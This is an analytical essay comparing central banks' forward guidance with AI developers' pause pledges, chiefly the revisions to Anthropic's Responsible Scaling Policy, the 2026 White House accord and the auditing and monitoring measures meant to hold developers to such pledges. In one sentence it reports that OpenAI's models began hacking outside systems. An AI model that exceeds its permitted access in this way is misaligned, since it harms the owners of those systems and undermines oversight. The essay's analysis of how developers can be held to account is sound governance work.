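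A developer that abandons a pause pledge for a reason outsiders can see might be forgiven, just as a company might be when it has such a reason to stop issuing profit forecasts. Withdrawing the pledge openly might also do the developer less lasting harm than quietly rewording it. But a forecast is not a promise, and investors lose useful information when a company stops issuing one, whereas they may well make money when a developer breaks a pause pledge.

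### Who would notice, and who would mind?

Traders judge central banks every working day. In the spring of 2018, they were confident that the Bank of England would raise interest rates on 10 May, until its governor, Mark Carney, gave a surprisingly cautious interview. BusinessWorld's *Central banks' forward guidance doesn't always map the route* (2018) reports that the pound fell 7 cents against the dollar within a couple of weeks and that nearly all of a panel of more than 60 economists changed their forecasts. When a bank publishes a forecast of its own interest rate, anyone can compare it with the path that market prices imply. Svensson (2014), in *Forward Guidance*, did this for Sweden and found a period when the two were far apart.

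Lenders can punish a central bank just by protecting themselves. If they expect more inflation, they ask for higher interest rates, which makes the bank's job harder. In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation enforces the bank's promise because the people it cheats also set wages and prices. An AI developer faces no single group that is both cheated by a broken pledge and able to punish the developer in this way.

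A company's staff come closest to being able to enforce its pledge. They see a breach first, and can resign or talk to a reporter. The press depends on them for information, and its reports can arrive late. For example, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staff who own shares also lose money if they cause trouble, which makes some of them slower to speak.

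Most customers buy a model because it is good at their work, and a developer that breaks its pledge to pause gives them a better one sooner. Investors have even less reason to mind a broken pledge. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who buys shares after reading that has accepted the risk, and a long pause would cost them more than a broken pledge, at least until something went badly wrong. Sam Altman put off OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

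Regulators are the only ones on this list who could impose a penalty without first deciding to give something up, but in the United States they have few tools for doing so. Outside evaluators can find faults, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, argues that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen would require companies to fix what evaluators find and to tell relevant outsiders when a model fails.

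### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise backed only by reputation. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). It is not a pause pledge, since it contains no trigger and no promise to stop.

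Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, came close to stating the theory of reputational enforcement when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Amodei signed too, but called it only "a start".

Reputation may help enforce the promise. Six rivals made the same public promise, so each can point to it when another falls short. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and to bring in outsiders who may catch problems that managers miss. The text acknowledges that Congress or regulators might turn the measures into law. If companies believed that a serious breach would lead to such a law, they would have a reason to hold one another to the promise. But Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, so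 that threat was weak in 2026.

Safety advocates replied that a morally binding pact is not the same as an enforceable one. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company can honestly meet the standards it sets for itself and still be dangerous.

Most of the signatories had also made safety promises before. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that gave the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described as non-binding. Nvidia and seven other companies made similar commitments that September, as Saenz reported for CNN in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. Only SpaceX's laboratory was new in 2026. In Barro and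 Gordon's model, people would decide how far to believe the new promise based on how well the other five had kept their earlier ones.

The accord calls for procedures that a large company can run fairly cheaply. By Barro's reasoning, a developer that planned to race ahead when the stakes were highest would comply until then, so compliance will reveal little about which developers would pause. The audits could still help by making a breach harder to hide. In the invented example, raising the chance of discovery from 50% to 60% would be enough to make the developer keep its pledge. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which would have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

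## What happened when central banks abandoned their guidance?

Between 2009 and 2022, six central banks promised, or seemed to promise, something about future interest rates or exchange rates, and circumstances then changed. Such guidance can end in four ways: the condition is met and the bank does what it promised, the bank changes the condition, it uses an escape clause (a stated circumstance in which it may depart from the promise), or it breaks its word. The six cases include all four outcomes, and the exact wording of the promise usually determines which one occurred.

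### Canada: thirteen months out of fourteen

In April 2009, with the world in recession, the Bank of Canada (2009) cut its interest rate to 0.25 per cent, the lowest it thought workable. In the headline of its press release, the Bank "commits to hold current policy rate" until the end of June 2010. The text underneath was closer to a forecast, stating that the rate "can be expected to remain at its current level" until then. Both statements were conditional on the outlook for inflation. To back them up, the Bank also offered commercial banks six- and twelve-month loans at between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent.

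Some listeners took the date as settled. Gregory Klump, chief economist of the Canadian Real Estate Association, said in CREA's *Bank of Canada cuts interest rates for last time in April* that the Bank of Canada had "removed any guesswork" about when rates would start to rise.

The Bank of Canada had expected inflation to stay below its 2 per cent target until the third quarter of 2011. A year later, it expected inflation to be slightly above 2 per cent over the coming year and the economy to reach full capacity a quarter sooner than first forecast. In April 2010 it withdrew its commitment to hold the overnight rate at 1/4 per cent but left the rate unchanged, as it announced in *Bank of Canada maintains overnight rate target at 1/4 per cent*. The Canadian dollar rose. The Bank first raised the rate on 1 June, 30 days before the promised date.

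The inflation outlook had changed enough to justify using the clause, and the Bank gave six weeks' notice before it acted. It had also held the rate down for thirteen of the fourteen months, which is presumably why hardly anyone remembers the episode as a failure.

### Britain: a threshold that arrived almost three years early

In August 2013, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee wrote that it "intends not to raise Bank Rate" from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent (Bank of England, 2013). Three escape clauses, which it called knockouts, could cancel this guidance. The first applied if the committee thought inflation more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher in 18 to 24 months. The second applied if the public's inflation expectations were no longer well anchored. The third applied if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low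 rates threatened the financial system in a way that no other tool could contain. Even then, the Monetary Policy Committee would reconsider the rate but not necessarily raise it. The Bank's own committees judged whether each knockout applied, while an outside agency measured unemployment.

Market interest rates in Britain for the next few years rose, the opposite of what the Bank wanted. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* (2013) attributes this partly to American rates and strong economic news, but also allows that traders might have expected a lower threshold or looser knockouts. An escape clause that protects a bank also gives its audience a reason to discount its promise.

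The Bank did not expect unemployment to reach 7 per cent until after 2016, according to Cebr (2013), a consultancy. Unemployment fell below that level in February 2014. Almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement, while output per worker barely grew, so firms needed many more staff to meet rising demand.

The committee left the rate unchanged and, in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), replaced the numerical threshold with a description of the economy and the likely path of rates. It estimated that the economy had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 per cent of national income, which it hoped to use up over two to three years. It said that rates, when they rose, would do so gradually and to a level well below the 5 per cent that had been normal before the crisis. Market prices implied a first rise in the second quarter of 2015,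 about the same as three months earlier. The rate stayed at 0.5 per cent until the Bank cut it in August 2016, and the first rise came in November 2017.

The Bank of England had never said it would raise interest rates as soon as unemployment reached 7 per cent, and economists' forecasts show that they came to understand this. The Bank's *Minutes November 2013* (2013) record that most economists polled by Reuters that autumn expected a rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 per cent. By late January they expected unemployment to reach the threshold about 18 months earlier than they had before, in early 2014, but the first rate rise only six months earlier. The expected gap between the two had therefore grown from about one quarter to five.

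Households had hardly noticed the guidance. When the Bank's regional agents gave companies a list of possible statements, 90 per cent picked the one that correctly described the guidance. In a separate survey, only about a fifth of households could do so, and 13 per cent thought the guidance meant that rates would rise sooner than they had previously expected.

The Bank of England held off raising interest rates for more than three years longer than it had promised, but that did little for its reputation. In June 2014, after its governor, Mark Carney, hinted that rates might rise earlier than markets expected, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend.

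### Switzerland: a promise with no way out

The Swiss National Bank made the firmest promise of any central bank in this group, though it concerned an exchange rate and so was not strictly forward guidance. During the euro crisis, nervous investors bought Swiss francs, and the rising franc hurt exporters and pushed down prices. In September 2011, the bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. It would enforce this minimum "with the utmost determination" and was ready to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities", according to Fox Business' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc*. The franc immediately fell by about 8 per cent.

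A central bank can create its own currency without limit, so the promise was feasible. It had no end date, exit condition or escape clause. Jean-Pierre Danthine, the bank's vice-chairman, came closest to giving an exit condition when a newspaper asked him for one. He said Switzerland would have to be in a totally different economic situation, with much higher inflation and noticeably less upward pressure on the franc (reported by investingLive, 2014).

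In January 2015, conditions were nearly the opposite. The bank was forecasting inflation of −0.1 per cent for the year, and the European Central Bank was about to start buying bonds on a huge scale, which would push the euro down further. On Monday 12 January, Danthine repeated that the floor was the cornerstone of Swiss monetary policy, and on Thursday the bank scrapped it with immediate effect.

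Baghdjian and Koltrowitz (2015), in *Swiss central bank shocks markets with currency 'tsunami'*, reported that a euro bought only 0.81 francs in the first minutes, before recovering to about 1.03. Swiss shares fell by more than 10 per cent, wiping out roughly 100 billion francs. Karsten Junius, an economist at a Zurich bank, said in Treasury & Risk's *When Central Bankers Eat Their Words* (2015) that the central bank's credibility had "suffered a bit", though others described the damage in stronger terms.

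The bank's reasons shifted over the following months. On the day the bank dropped the floor, its chairman, Thomas Jordan, said that the franc was less overvalued than in 2011 and that the floor was therefore "no longer justified" (Jordan (2015), *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*). By April he was arguing that only permanent and rapidly growing purchases of euros could have maintained the floor (Jordan (2015), *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*). The January account suggests that the floor had done its job, while the April account suggests that it had become too expensive to keep. Zurbrügg (2015), in *After the minimum exchange rate*, wrote for the bank's governing board that the floor had served the economy well. Danthine said afterwards that it had been "absolutely certain" to end one day, and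 that traders who thought otherwise were narrow-minded (Central Banking's *SNB’s Danthine*).

The bank could hardly have given notice, because if Danthine had hinted on the Monday that the floor was in doubt, every holder of euros would have tried to sell them to the bank at 1.20 before it stopped buying. His reassurance was therefore very weak evidence that the floor would last, since he would have had to say the same thing whether it had three days left or three years. An AI developer that ends a pause early does not face such a rush and can announce the change weeks ahead, so it would have much less excuse for a surprise.

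### Australia: "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia made two linked commitments during the pandemic, and later published a frank review of each. In March 2020, its board cut the cash rate, its policy rate, to 0.25 per cent and promised not to raise it until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would be "sustainably" between 2 and 3 per cent. This promise depended on economic conditions and had no date. The bank also set a target of 0.25 per cent, later 0.10 per cent, for the interest rate, or yield, on three-year government bonds, and undertook to buy the bonds whenever the yield rose above the target.

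Over the next year the board made its promise on the cash rate stricter and more specific, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*. From the autumn of 2020 the board would wait for actual, rather than forecast, inflation to be in the target range. It added that wages would have to grow materially faster. It also began to state what its forecasts implied about timing, first "at least three years" and then, from February 2021, not "until 2024 at the earliest".

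Governor Philip Lowe also said that wages would probably need to grow by more than 3 per cent a year, and commentators began to treat that figure as a target. But people remembered the year best. The bank concluded in its review that they found a date easier to understand and remember than a set of conditions, and that many took 2024 as a promise.

The yield target strengthened this impression, because from October 2020 it applied to a bond that matured in April 2024. While the bank was holding down that bond's yield, it could hardly announce that it might raise rates in 2022. Changing either the date or the target would have undermined the other.

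The Reserve Bank of Australia's target for the yield on the April 2024 bond failed first. On 27 October 2021, the statistics office reported higher inflation than forecasters had expected, and investors began to sell the bond. The bank had defended the target during earlier selling, but this time it waited for the board to meet the following week. Traders took its inaction as a signal. The yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 per cent in two days, according to the bank's *Review of the Yield Target*, even though the official target was still 0.10 per cent. The board abolished the target on 2 November.

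The board then raised the cash rate in May 2022, about 20 months before the start of 2024. It considered its condition met, although inflation was by then above the 2 to 3 per cent range the condition specified. Read literally, the promise would have forbidden a rise until inflation fell back into the range by itself. The wording had not allowed for inflation above the range, and the board sensibly read "within" as "at least".

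In its reviews, the Reserve Bank of Australia called the end of the yield target "disorderly" and admitted that both episodes had harmed its reputation. Many Australians had borrowed heavily in the meantime. New commitments for housing loans rose by as much as 77 per cent in the two years after the first pandemic rate cut, although the bank lists several other causes, including government grants for first-time buyers.

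The bank also identified moments when it could have left the yield target quietly. In September 2021 the yield on the April 2024 bond was close to zero, well below the target, so dropping the target then would have caused little disruption. Some senior staff had discussed an early exit in July for this reason. The board kept the target as insurance against another wave of the virus, and because the bank was still some way from its goals. Promises are easiest to withdraw before anyone tests them, but there also seems to be the least reason to withdraw them then.

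### Europe and America in 2022: larger rises than announced

The last two cases concern promises about raising rates, made only weeks ahead, when inflation in both places was the highest for decades.

On 9 June 2022, the European Central Bank announced that it intended to raise its rates by a quarter of a percentage point in July. It expected another rise in September, whose size would depend on the outlook for inflation, but it attached no such condition to the July rise. Inflation in the euro area rose from 8.1 per cent in May to 8.6 per cent in June, and on 21 July the bank raised its rates by half a point, its first increase in eleven years. Press reports two days earlier had prepared traders for the larger step, so the euro rose only briefly. Christine Lagarde, the bank's president, said that the earlier guidance about September no longer applied and that the bank would now decide meeting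 by meeting.

In the United States, Jerome Powell told reporters on 4 May that the Federal Reserve's committee was not actively considering raising interest rates by three quarters of a percentage point. He said it might raise them by half a point at each of the next couple of meetings if the economy developed as expected. Share prices rose by about 3 per cent that afternoon. On 10 June, official figures put inflation at 8.6 per cent, although forecasters had thought it was levelling off, and a survey suggested households had begun to expect higher inflation for years to come. Share prices fell by almost 4 per cent the following Monday as traders came to expect a larger rise, and on 15 June the committee raised rates by three quarters of a point.

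Powell called the survey result eye-catching, but its compilers revised the figure from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent two weeks later. He also said he did not expect rate rises of that size to be common, and the committee then made three more in a row.

### Sorting the cases

The table gives the outcome in each case, judged by what the bank wrote or said rather than how people interpreted it. Australia appears twice because its two commitments ended differently.

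| Promise | What would end it | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2009: rate stays at 0.25 per cent | End of June 2010, or a change in the inflation outlook | Rate rose 30 days early, after six weeks' notice | Escape clause used |
| Britain, 2013: no rise from 0.5 per cent | Unemployment at 7 per cent, or one of three knockouts | Threshold reached in six months; no rise until 2017 | Condition met, promise kept |
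| Switzerland, 2011: a euro buys at least 1.20 francs | Nothing stated | Dropped overnight after three years and four months | Promise broken |
| Australia, 2020: no rise in the cash rate | Inflation sustainably within 2 to 3 per cent | Board changed the condition in 2020; rate rose in 2022 with inflation above the range | Condition redefined |
| Australia, 2020: ceiling on a bond yield | A decision of the board | Bank stopped enforcing it days before abolishing it | Promise broken |
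| Euro area, 2022: quarter-point rise in July | Nothing stated for July | Half-point rise | Promise broken |
| United States, 2022: half-point rises | An economy that departed from forecasts | Three-quarter-point rise | Escape clause used |

Some of these verdicts are close. The Bank of England promised only to wait until unemployment fell to 7 per cent, and it did wait, but Britain could still count as a redefined condition because the Bank replaced the number with a description as soon as the number became awkward. The European Central Bank could have made the same decision without breaking its pledge if it had made its July intention depend on the June inflation figures, as it did for September.

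The outcomes also differ greatly in seriousness, which a count of broken promises would miss. The European Central Bank departed by a quarter of a point from a promise it had made six weeks earlier, and this probably did the bank more good than harm. When the Swiss National Bank broke its promise, the Swiss stock market fell by a tenth in a morning.

### Why people heard a promise

Both the public and professionals took central banks' guidance to be firmer than its wording. Australians accused their central bank of breaking a promise about 2024 that appears nowhere in its statements. In December 2013, Britain's official forecaster, the OBR, made a similar mistake in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013). The Bank of England had written that it "intends not to" raise its interest rate before unemployment reached 7 per cent, but the OBR wrote that the Bank "will not consider"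 doing so.

This is partly because conditions are hard to remember. A household deciding on a mortgage wants to know when its payments will go up, and "sustainably within the 2 to 3 per cent target range" doesn't answer that the way "2024" does. When newspapers shorten the guidance, they keep the date.

But the banks encouraged the stronger reading. The Bank of Canada put "commits" in its headline and "can be expected" in its text. In Australia, the board considered explaining more fully how uncertain its forecast was but decided against it, partly because this might "muddy" the message and weaken the policy. The board was trying to reassure people in a pandemic, not deceive them, and a firm-sounding message reassures better than a hedged one. Still, a bank in this position benefits when people think it is more certain than it is, and it can point to its conditions if things go wrong. The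 Australian bank did this, accurately, and the public was no less angry.

A developer can likewise state a pause pledge firmly to its staff and the press but include a right of revision in the document. Australia's experience suggests that this right won't protect the developer's reputation much, however clearly it is worded.

### Forecast error or second thoughts?

Some of these banks may have given in to time inconsistency, and others may simply have forecast the economy badly. One test is whether the bank would have written an exception into its promise had it known what was coming. If it would have, it made a forecasting mistake. If the exception would have defeated the purpose of the promise, the bank changed its mind about a sacrifice it had promised to make.

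In all four cases, the bank's forecast was wrong. The Canadian and American banks had already written an exception into their guidance. The European Central Bank would surely have added one for inflation of 8.6 per cent, since its planned quarter-point rise was never meant to hold regardless of the data. The Bank of England didn't need an exception because it kept its word despite the forecast error.

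Australia's guidance on the cash rate also failed mostly because of a forecast error, one that other central banks shared. In February 2022, Sweden's central bank still expected its first rate rise in 2024, but it raised its rate that April. The Bank of Canada signalled a first rise in 2023, then in the second half of 2022, and raised its rate in March 2022. These banks had different wording and different governments, but they were wrong in the same direction within months of each other. This suggests a common shock more than a shared unwillingness to keep their word.

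The Australian bank's yield target is harder to classify. The bank would gladly have included an exception for a rapid recovery, and in its review it wished it had abandoned the target earlier. But by October 2021 borrowers had already benefited from the low rates, and defending the target would have meant buying large amounts of bonds at prices the bank expected to fall. Both explanations are consistent with its decision to abandon the target.

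Switzerland is the clearest case of time inconsistency in the group. The floor was meant to hold when investors were desperate to buy francs. An exception for heavy upward pressure on the franc would have made it useless in 2011, because speculators would have created that pressure. The Swiss National Bank promised unlimited purchases and benefited from a stable franc for more than three years while most people believed it. It gave up the floor when the purchases threatened to become very large. In its defence, the European Central Bank's bond-buying was new in scale, and the Swiss National Bank had always called the floor temporary. But the promise of unlimited purchases was meant to cover heavy buying.

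Even where banks abandoned their guidance because their forecasts were wrong, their incentives may have contributed to the errors. A bank that wants people to expect low rates has a reason to dwell on gloomy forecasts, and may do so sincerely. The Australian board admitted that it had concentrated on insuring against bad outcomes and paid too little attention to good ones. It has since resolved to examine a wider range of scenarios.

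Most of this record is little help in judging whether the maker of a pause pledge has the resolve to keep it. Central banks generally promised to keep rates low for as long as their own goals required it, so they seldom had to do anything they disliked. Eggertsson and Woodford's theory calls for a harder promise, to keep rates low even after the recovery has arrived. The Australian bank made a mild version of that promise when it agreed to wait for actual inflation before raising rates, and it mostly did wait, perhaps for too long. Only the Swiss promise committed a bank to large and growing costs with no limit, and the bank did not keep it.

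### What the cases leave open

The sample is small, with seven promises from six banks. The Australian, European and American banks abandoned their four promises in 2021 and 2022 because of the inflation that followed the pandemic, so those four are not much better than a single observation. All seven are also famous disappointments, so they are no basis for estimating how often central banks go back on their guidance.

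Guidance that banks kept gets much less attention. In March 2020, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand committed to holding its rate at 0.25 per cent for at least a year, and it held the rate there until October 2021. The Reserve Bank of Australia bought bonds in phases of a few months, kept to the minimum length it had set for each phase, and ended the programme smoothly in February 2022, while it was abandoning its longer-term promises.

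The failures also all came when the economy was stronger, or inflation higher, than expected, because only then is a promise to keep rates low hard to keep, whatever the bank's character. When the economy is weaker than expected, the bank wants low rates anyway and extends the promise, as the Federal Reserve did twice in 2012.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guidance. The three-year yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day the Reserve Bank of Australia announced its measures in March 2020, but the bank also cut its rate and offered cheap loans to banks, and it acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects. A vaguer promise might have spared its reputation but left borrowing more expensive in the worst months of the pandemic. The bank thinks the support was worth having, but would have preferred to give it with an earlier or less firm end date.

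### Guidance in 2026

The Federal Reserve has since gone further than the others in abandoning guidance. Kevin Warsh, its new chairman, had argued in April 2025 that guidance has little role in normal times and that policymakers who publish forecasts "can become prisoners of their own words" (quoted in Drautzburg and colleagues). At his first meeting, in June 2026, the committee dropped guidance from its statement, which was less than half as long as the last one under his predecessor. Warsh told reporters that guidance was "not well suited to the current policy conjuncture" (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*). Share prices fell sharply and bond yields rose (PBS, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh holds first news conference*), although the chance of higher rates had as much to do with this as the shorter statement.

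The committee still publishes its chart of individual forecasts, but Warsh did not contribute one. Of the 18 officials who did, nine expected at least one rate rise in 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. Derek Tang, an analyst, told Daly that investors might demand higher interest rates to compensate for the extra uncertainty. Yelena Shulyatyeva, an economist at the Conference Board, a business research group, said that long-term rates could fall if the Federal Reserve became more believable on inflation.

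Warsh has not given up conditions altogether. In August 2026 he committed himself "to a monetary policy discipline, not to a decision", and stated a standard for action, which was that the committee had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed". In September the committee judged that inflation had not met this standard and raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). "Sufficient speed" is a vague trigger, but everyone knew the committee would judge it, and the committee acted on it within weeks. In October it held the rate and named no next step, and Warsh told reporters that incoming information would help it decide, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript.

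Other banks did not go as far. The European Central Bank kept its meeting-by-meeting approach after 2022 and in 2025 still declined to commit to a path for rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia decided in 2022 that it would not always give guidance, that any guidance would usually be qualitative and short-term, and that it would reserve stronger guidance for when its rate is again near zero. Economists quoted in The Journal (2026) expect the Federal Reserve to face the same question in the next crisis, when a promise about future rates may be one of the few tools it has left.

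## What happened to the pause promises AI developers made?

Anthropic made the best-known conditional pause pledge in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026 without having paused under it. AI developers write their promises into documents they can replace, and they have usually changed the wording before a promise came due. The central banks mostly left their promises in place until economic conditions forced them to choose whether to keep them.

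### The clause and its exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted dangerous abilities into levels and set out the safeguards each one required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

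Anthropic's 2023 policy was a much fuller pledge than Amodei's aside of November 2026. If a model became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had kept the pledge, and it named no penalty for breaking it. The policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A rival company's mere carelessness would not have met that standard.

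The first big rewrite came in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company still promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, but it changed many of the surrounding commitments. It had promised a full round of tests every three months and now allowed six months between rounds. It had promised to test early enough to leave a fixed safety margin before a threshold and now required only informal estimates. It replaced its list of specific safeguards for ASL-3, the next level up, with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve. A new footnote let it lower its safeguards if any competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

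Anthropic admitted at the same time to four lapses under the old policy. It finished its latest tests three days late. It changed some test tasks without updating the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking.

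Few outsiders would have found out about a three-day delay, so Anthropic's admission counts in its favour. But in two of the four cases, the late tests and the missing margin, Anthropic responded by loosening the rule it had failed to meet.

Two smaller revisions followed in the spring of 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old wording exempted the company from stopping just one kind of insider, highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new wording extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had recruited or coerced.

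### A promise kept in doubt

Eight days later Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, adding filters that block dangerous requests and answers and strengthening protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model could give people with basic scientific training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons, which was the relevant threshold. But the 2024 rewrite required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and Anthropic could no longer make that case.

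A central bank in the same position would count as having met its condition and kept its promise. The wording helped because it put the burden of proof on the company, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards.

The date of the May revision will make sceptics suspect that Anthropic weakened its security standard until it could meet it. Anthropic explained that a novice is far more likely to get weapons advice by tricking the model's filters than by stealing the model, so a few employees skilled enough to steal it hardly affect that danger. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the changes. But a company would say the same if it had discovered in early May that it could not guard against its own engineers by the end of the month. The March revision also came shortly before a deadline, since the commitment to define the next level's tests would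 have fallen due with the first ASL-3 model, about seven weeks later.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unilateral pause. Ambiguity around the policy's thresholds was part of the reason, but the document gives most space to what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

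The new policy lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and in another what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old standard, which required work to stop unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, survives mainly in the industry column. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following" that column alone. The remaining pause commitment depends on the state of the competition. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026, according to the policy page that Anthropic updated on 2 December.

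In April 2026, after readers had asked for clearer wording, Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the current text, the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. Neither statement promises much, because any company is free to pause or to consider pausing.

Anthropic replaced its pause pledge with a roadmap of dated safety goals, which it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks its models pose. It has kept some of these looser promises very well. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an in-house method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses, and the company had only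 moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with paid competitions it had run between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal had a deadline, a standard to match and a method of judging the result, all of which the old pause clause lacked.

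Anthropic also says it will try not to lower a roadmap goal simply because it has failed to reach it. That would have been a valuable addition to the 2023 pledge, which did not limit the company's reasons for changing the text.

### The threshold that arrived in November

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its most important thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. That means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times more effective in a normal year, they would make it 81 times more effective in a doubled year.

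*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the announcement emerged. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had happened before. On 9 November, it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in existing ones. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

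An outside evaluator had already come close to the same conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner notes that METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. A week before the date METR examined, Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold so that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if AI was making it much faster than it would otherwise have been. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven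 difficult to operationalize".

Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for security threats and insider misconduct, pursue ambitious security research, and have outsiders review its risk reports. It does not commit Anthropic to stop development, and the industry column calls for much more at this threshold, including security strong enough to block most attacks by well-resourced states.

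Nobody can say whether the old pledge would have forced a pause. The versions in force during most of 2025 had a similar threshold with its own required safeguards, but Anthropic has since redefined the threshold three times, and it might have had the safeguards ready. Under the old text, though, it would have had to show that they were ready or halt. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met on expectations alone, earlier than a company looking for excuses would have. It also matters that Anthropic made the declaration in a prospectus, because the law punishes companies that mislead investors there, while no law obliged it to keep its 2023 pledge.

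### Breach or revision?

Holden Karnofsky defended the change by arguing that if-then commitments had always come with escape clauses and had aimed to shape public policy. Good evidence supports both points. The 2023 text had an emergency exception, the 2024 text had a wider one, and Anthropic's board could amend the policy throughout. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic maintains that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". The frameworks also influenced public policy. GovAI's commentary describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

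The critics' best evidence is what people were told. The former believer counted more than a dozen assurances from staff that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. The published text did not say this, but most people learn what a long policy document means from employees' explanations. Australians likewise heard "2024" as a firmer promise than the Australian board had made. That board had chosen to play down its uncertainty to keep its message clear, whereas it is not known whether Anthropic's managers encouraged their staff's version or just failed to correct it.

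Part of the disagreement is over what the pledge was for. If its purpose was to show other companies and governments a workable rule they could adopt, dropping the unilateral part loses little, because the aim was always a rule for everybody, and a company that ruined itself by obeying the rule alone would discourage others from adopting it. If the purpose was to guarantee that Anthropic, at least, would not build a model it could not make safe, an exception for when other companies carry on removes nearly everything the guarantee covered, because other companies carrying on is the normal condition of the industry, as it was in 2023. An exception for heavy buying of francs would have emptied the Swiss promise in the same way. Engineers who joined the company for the guarantee had reason to feel that they had lost it, whatever the amendment procedure allowed.

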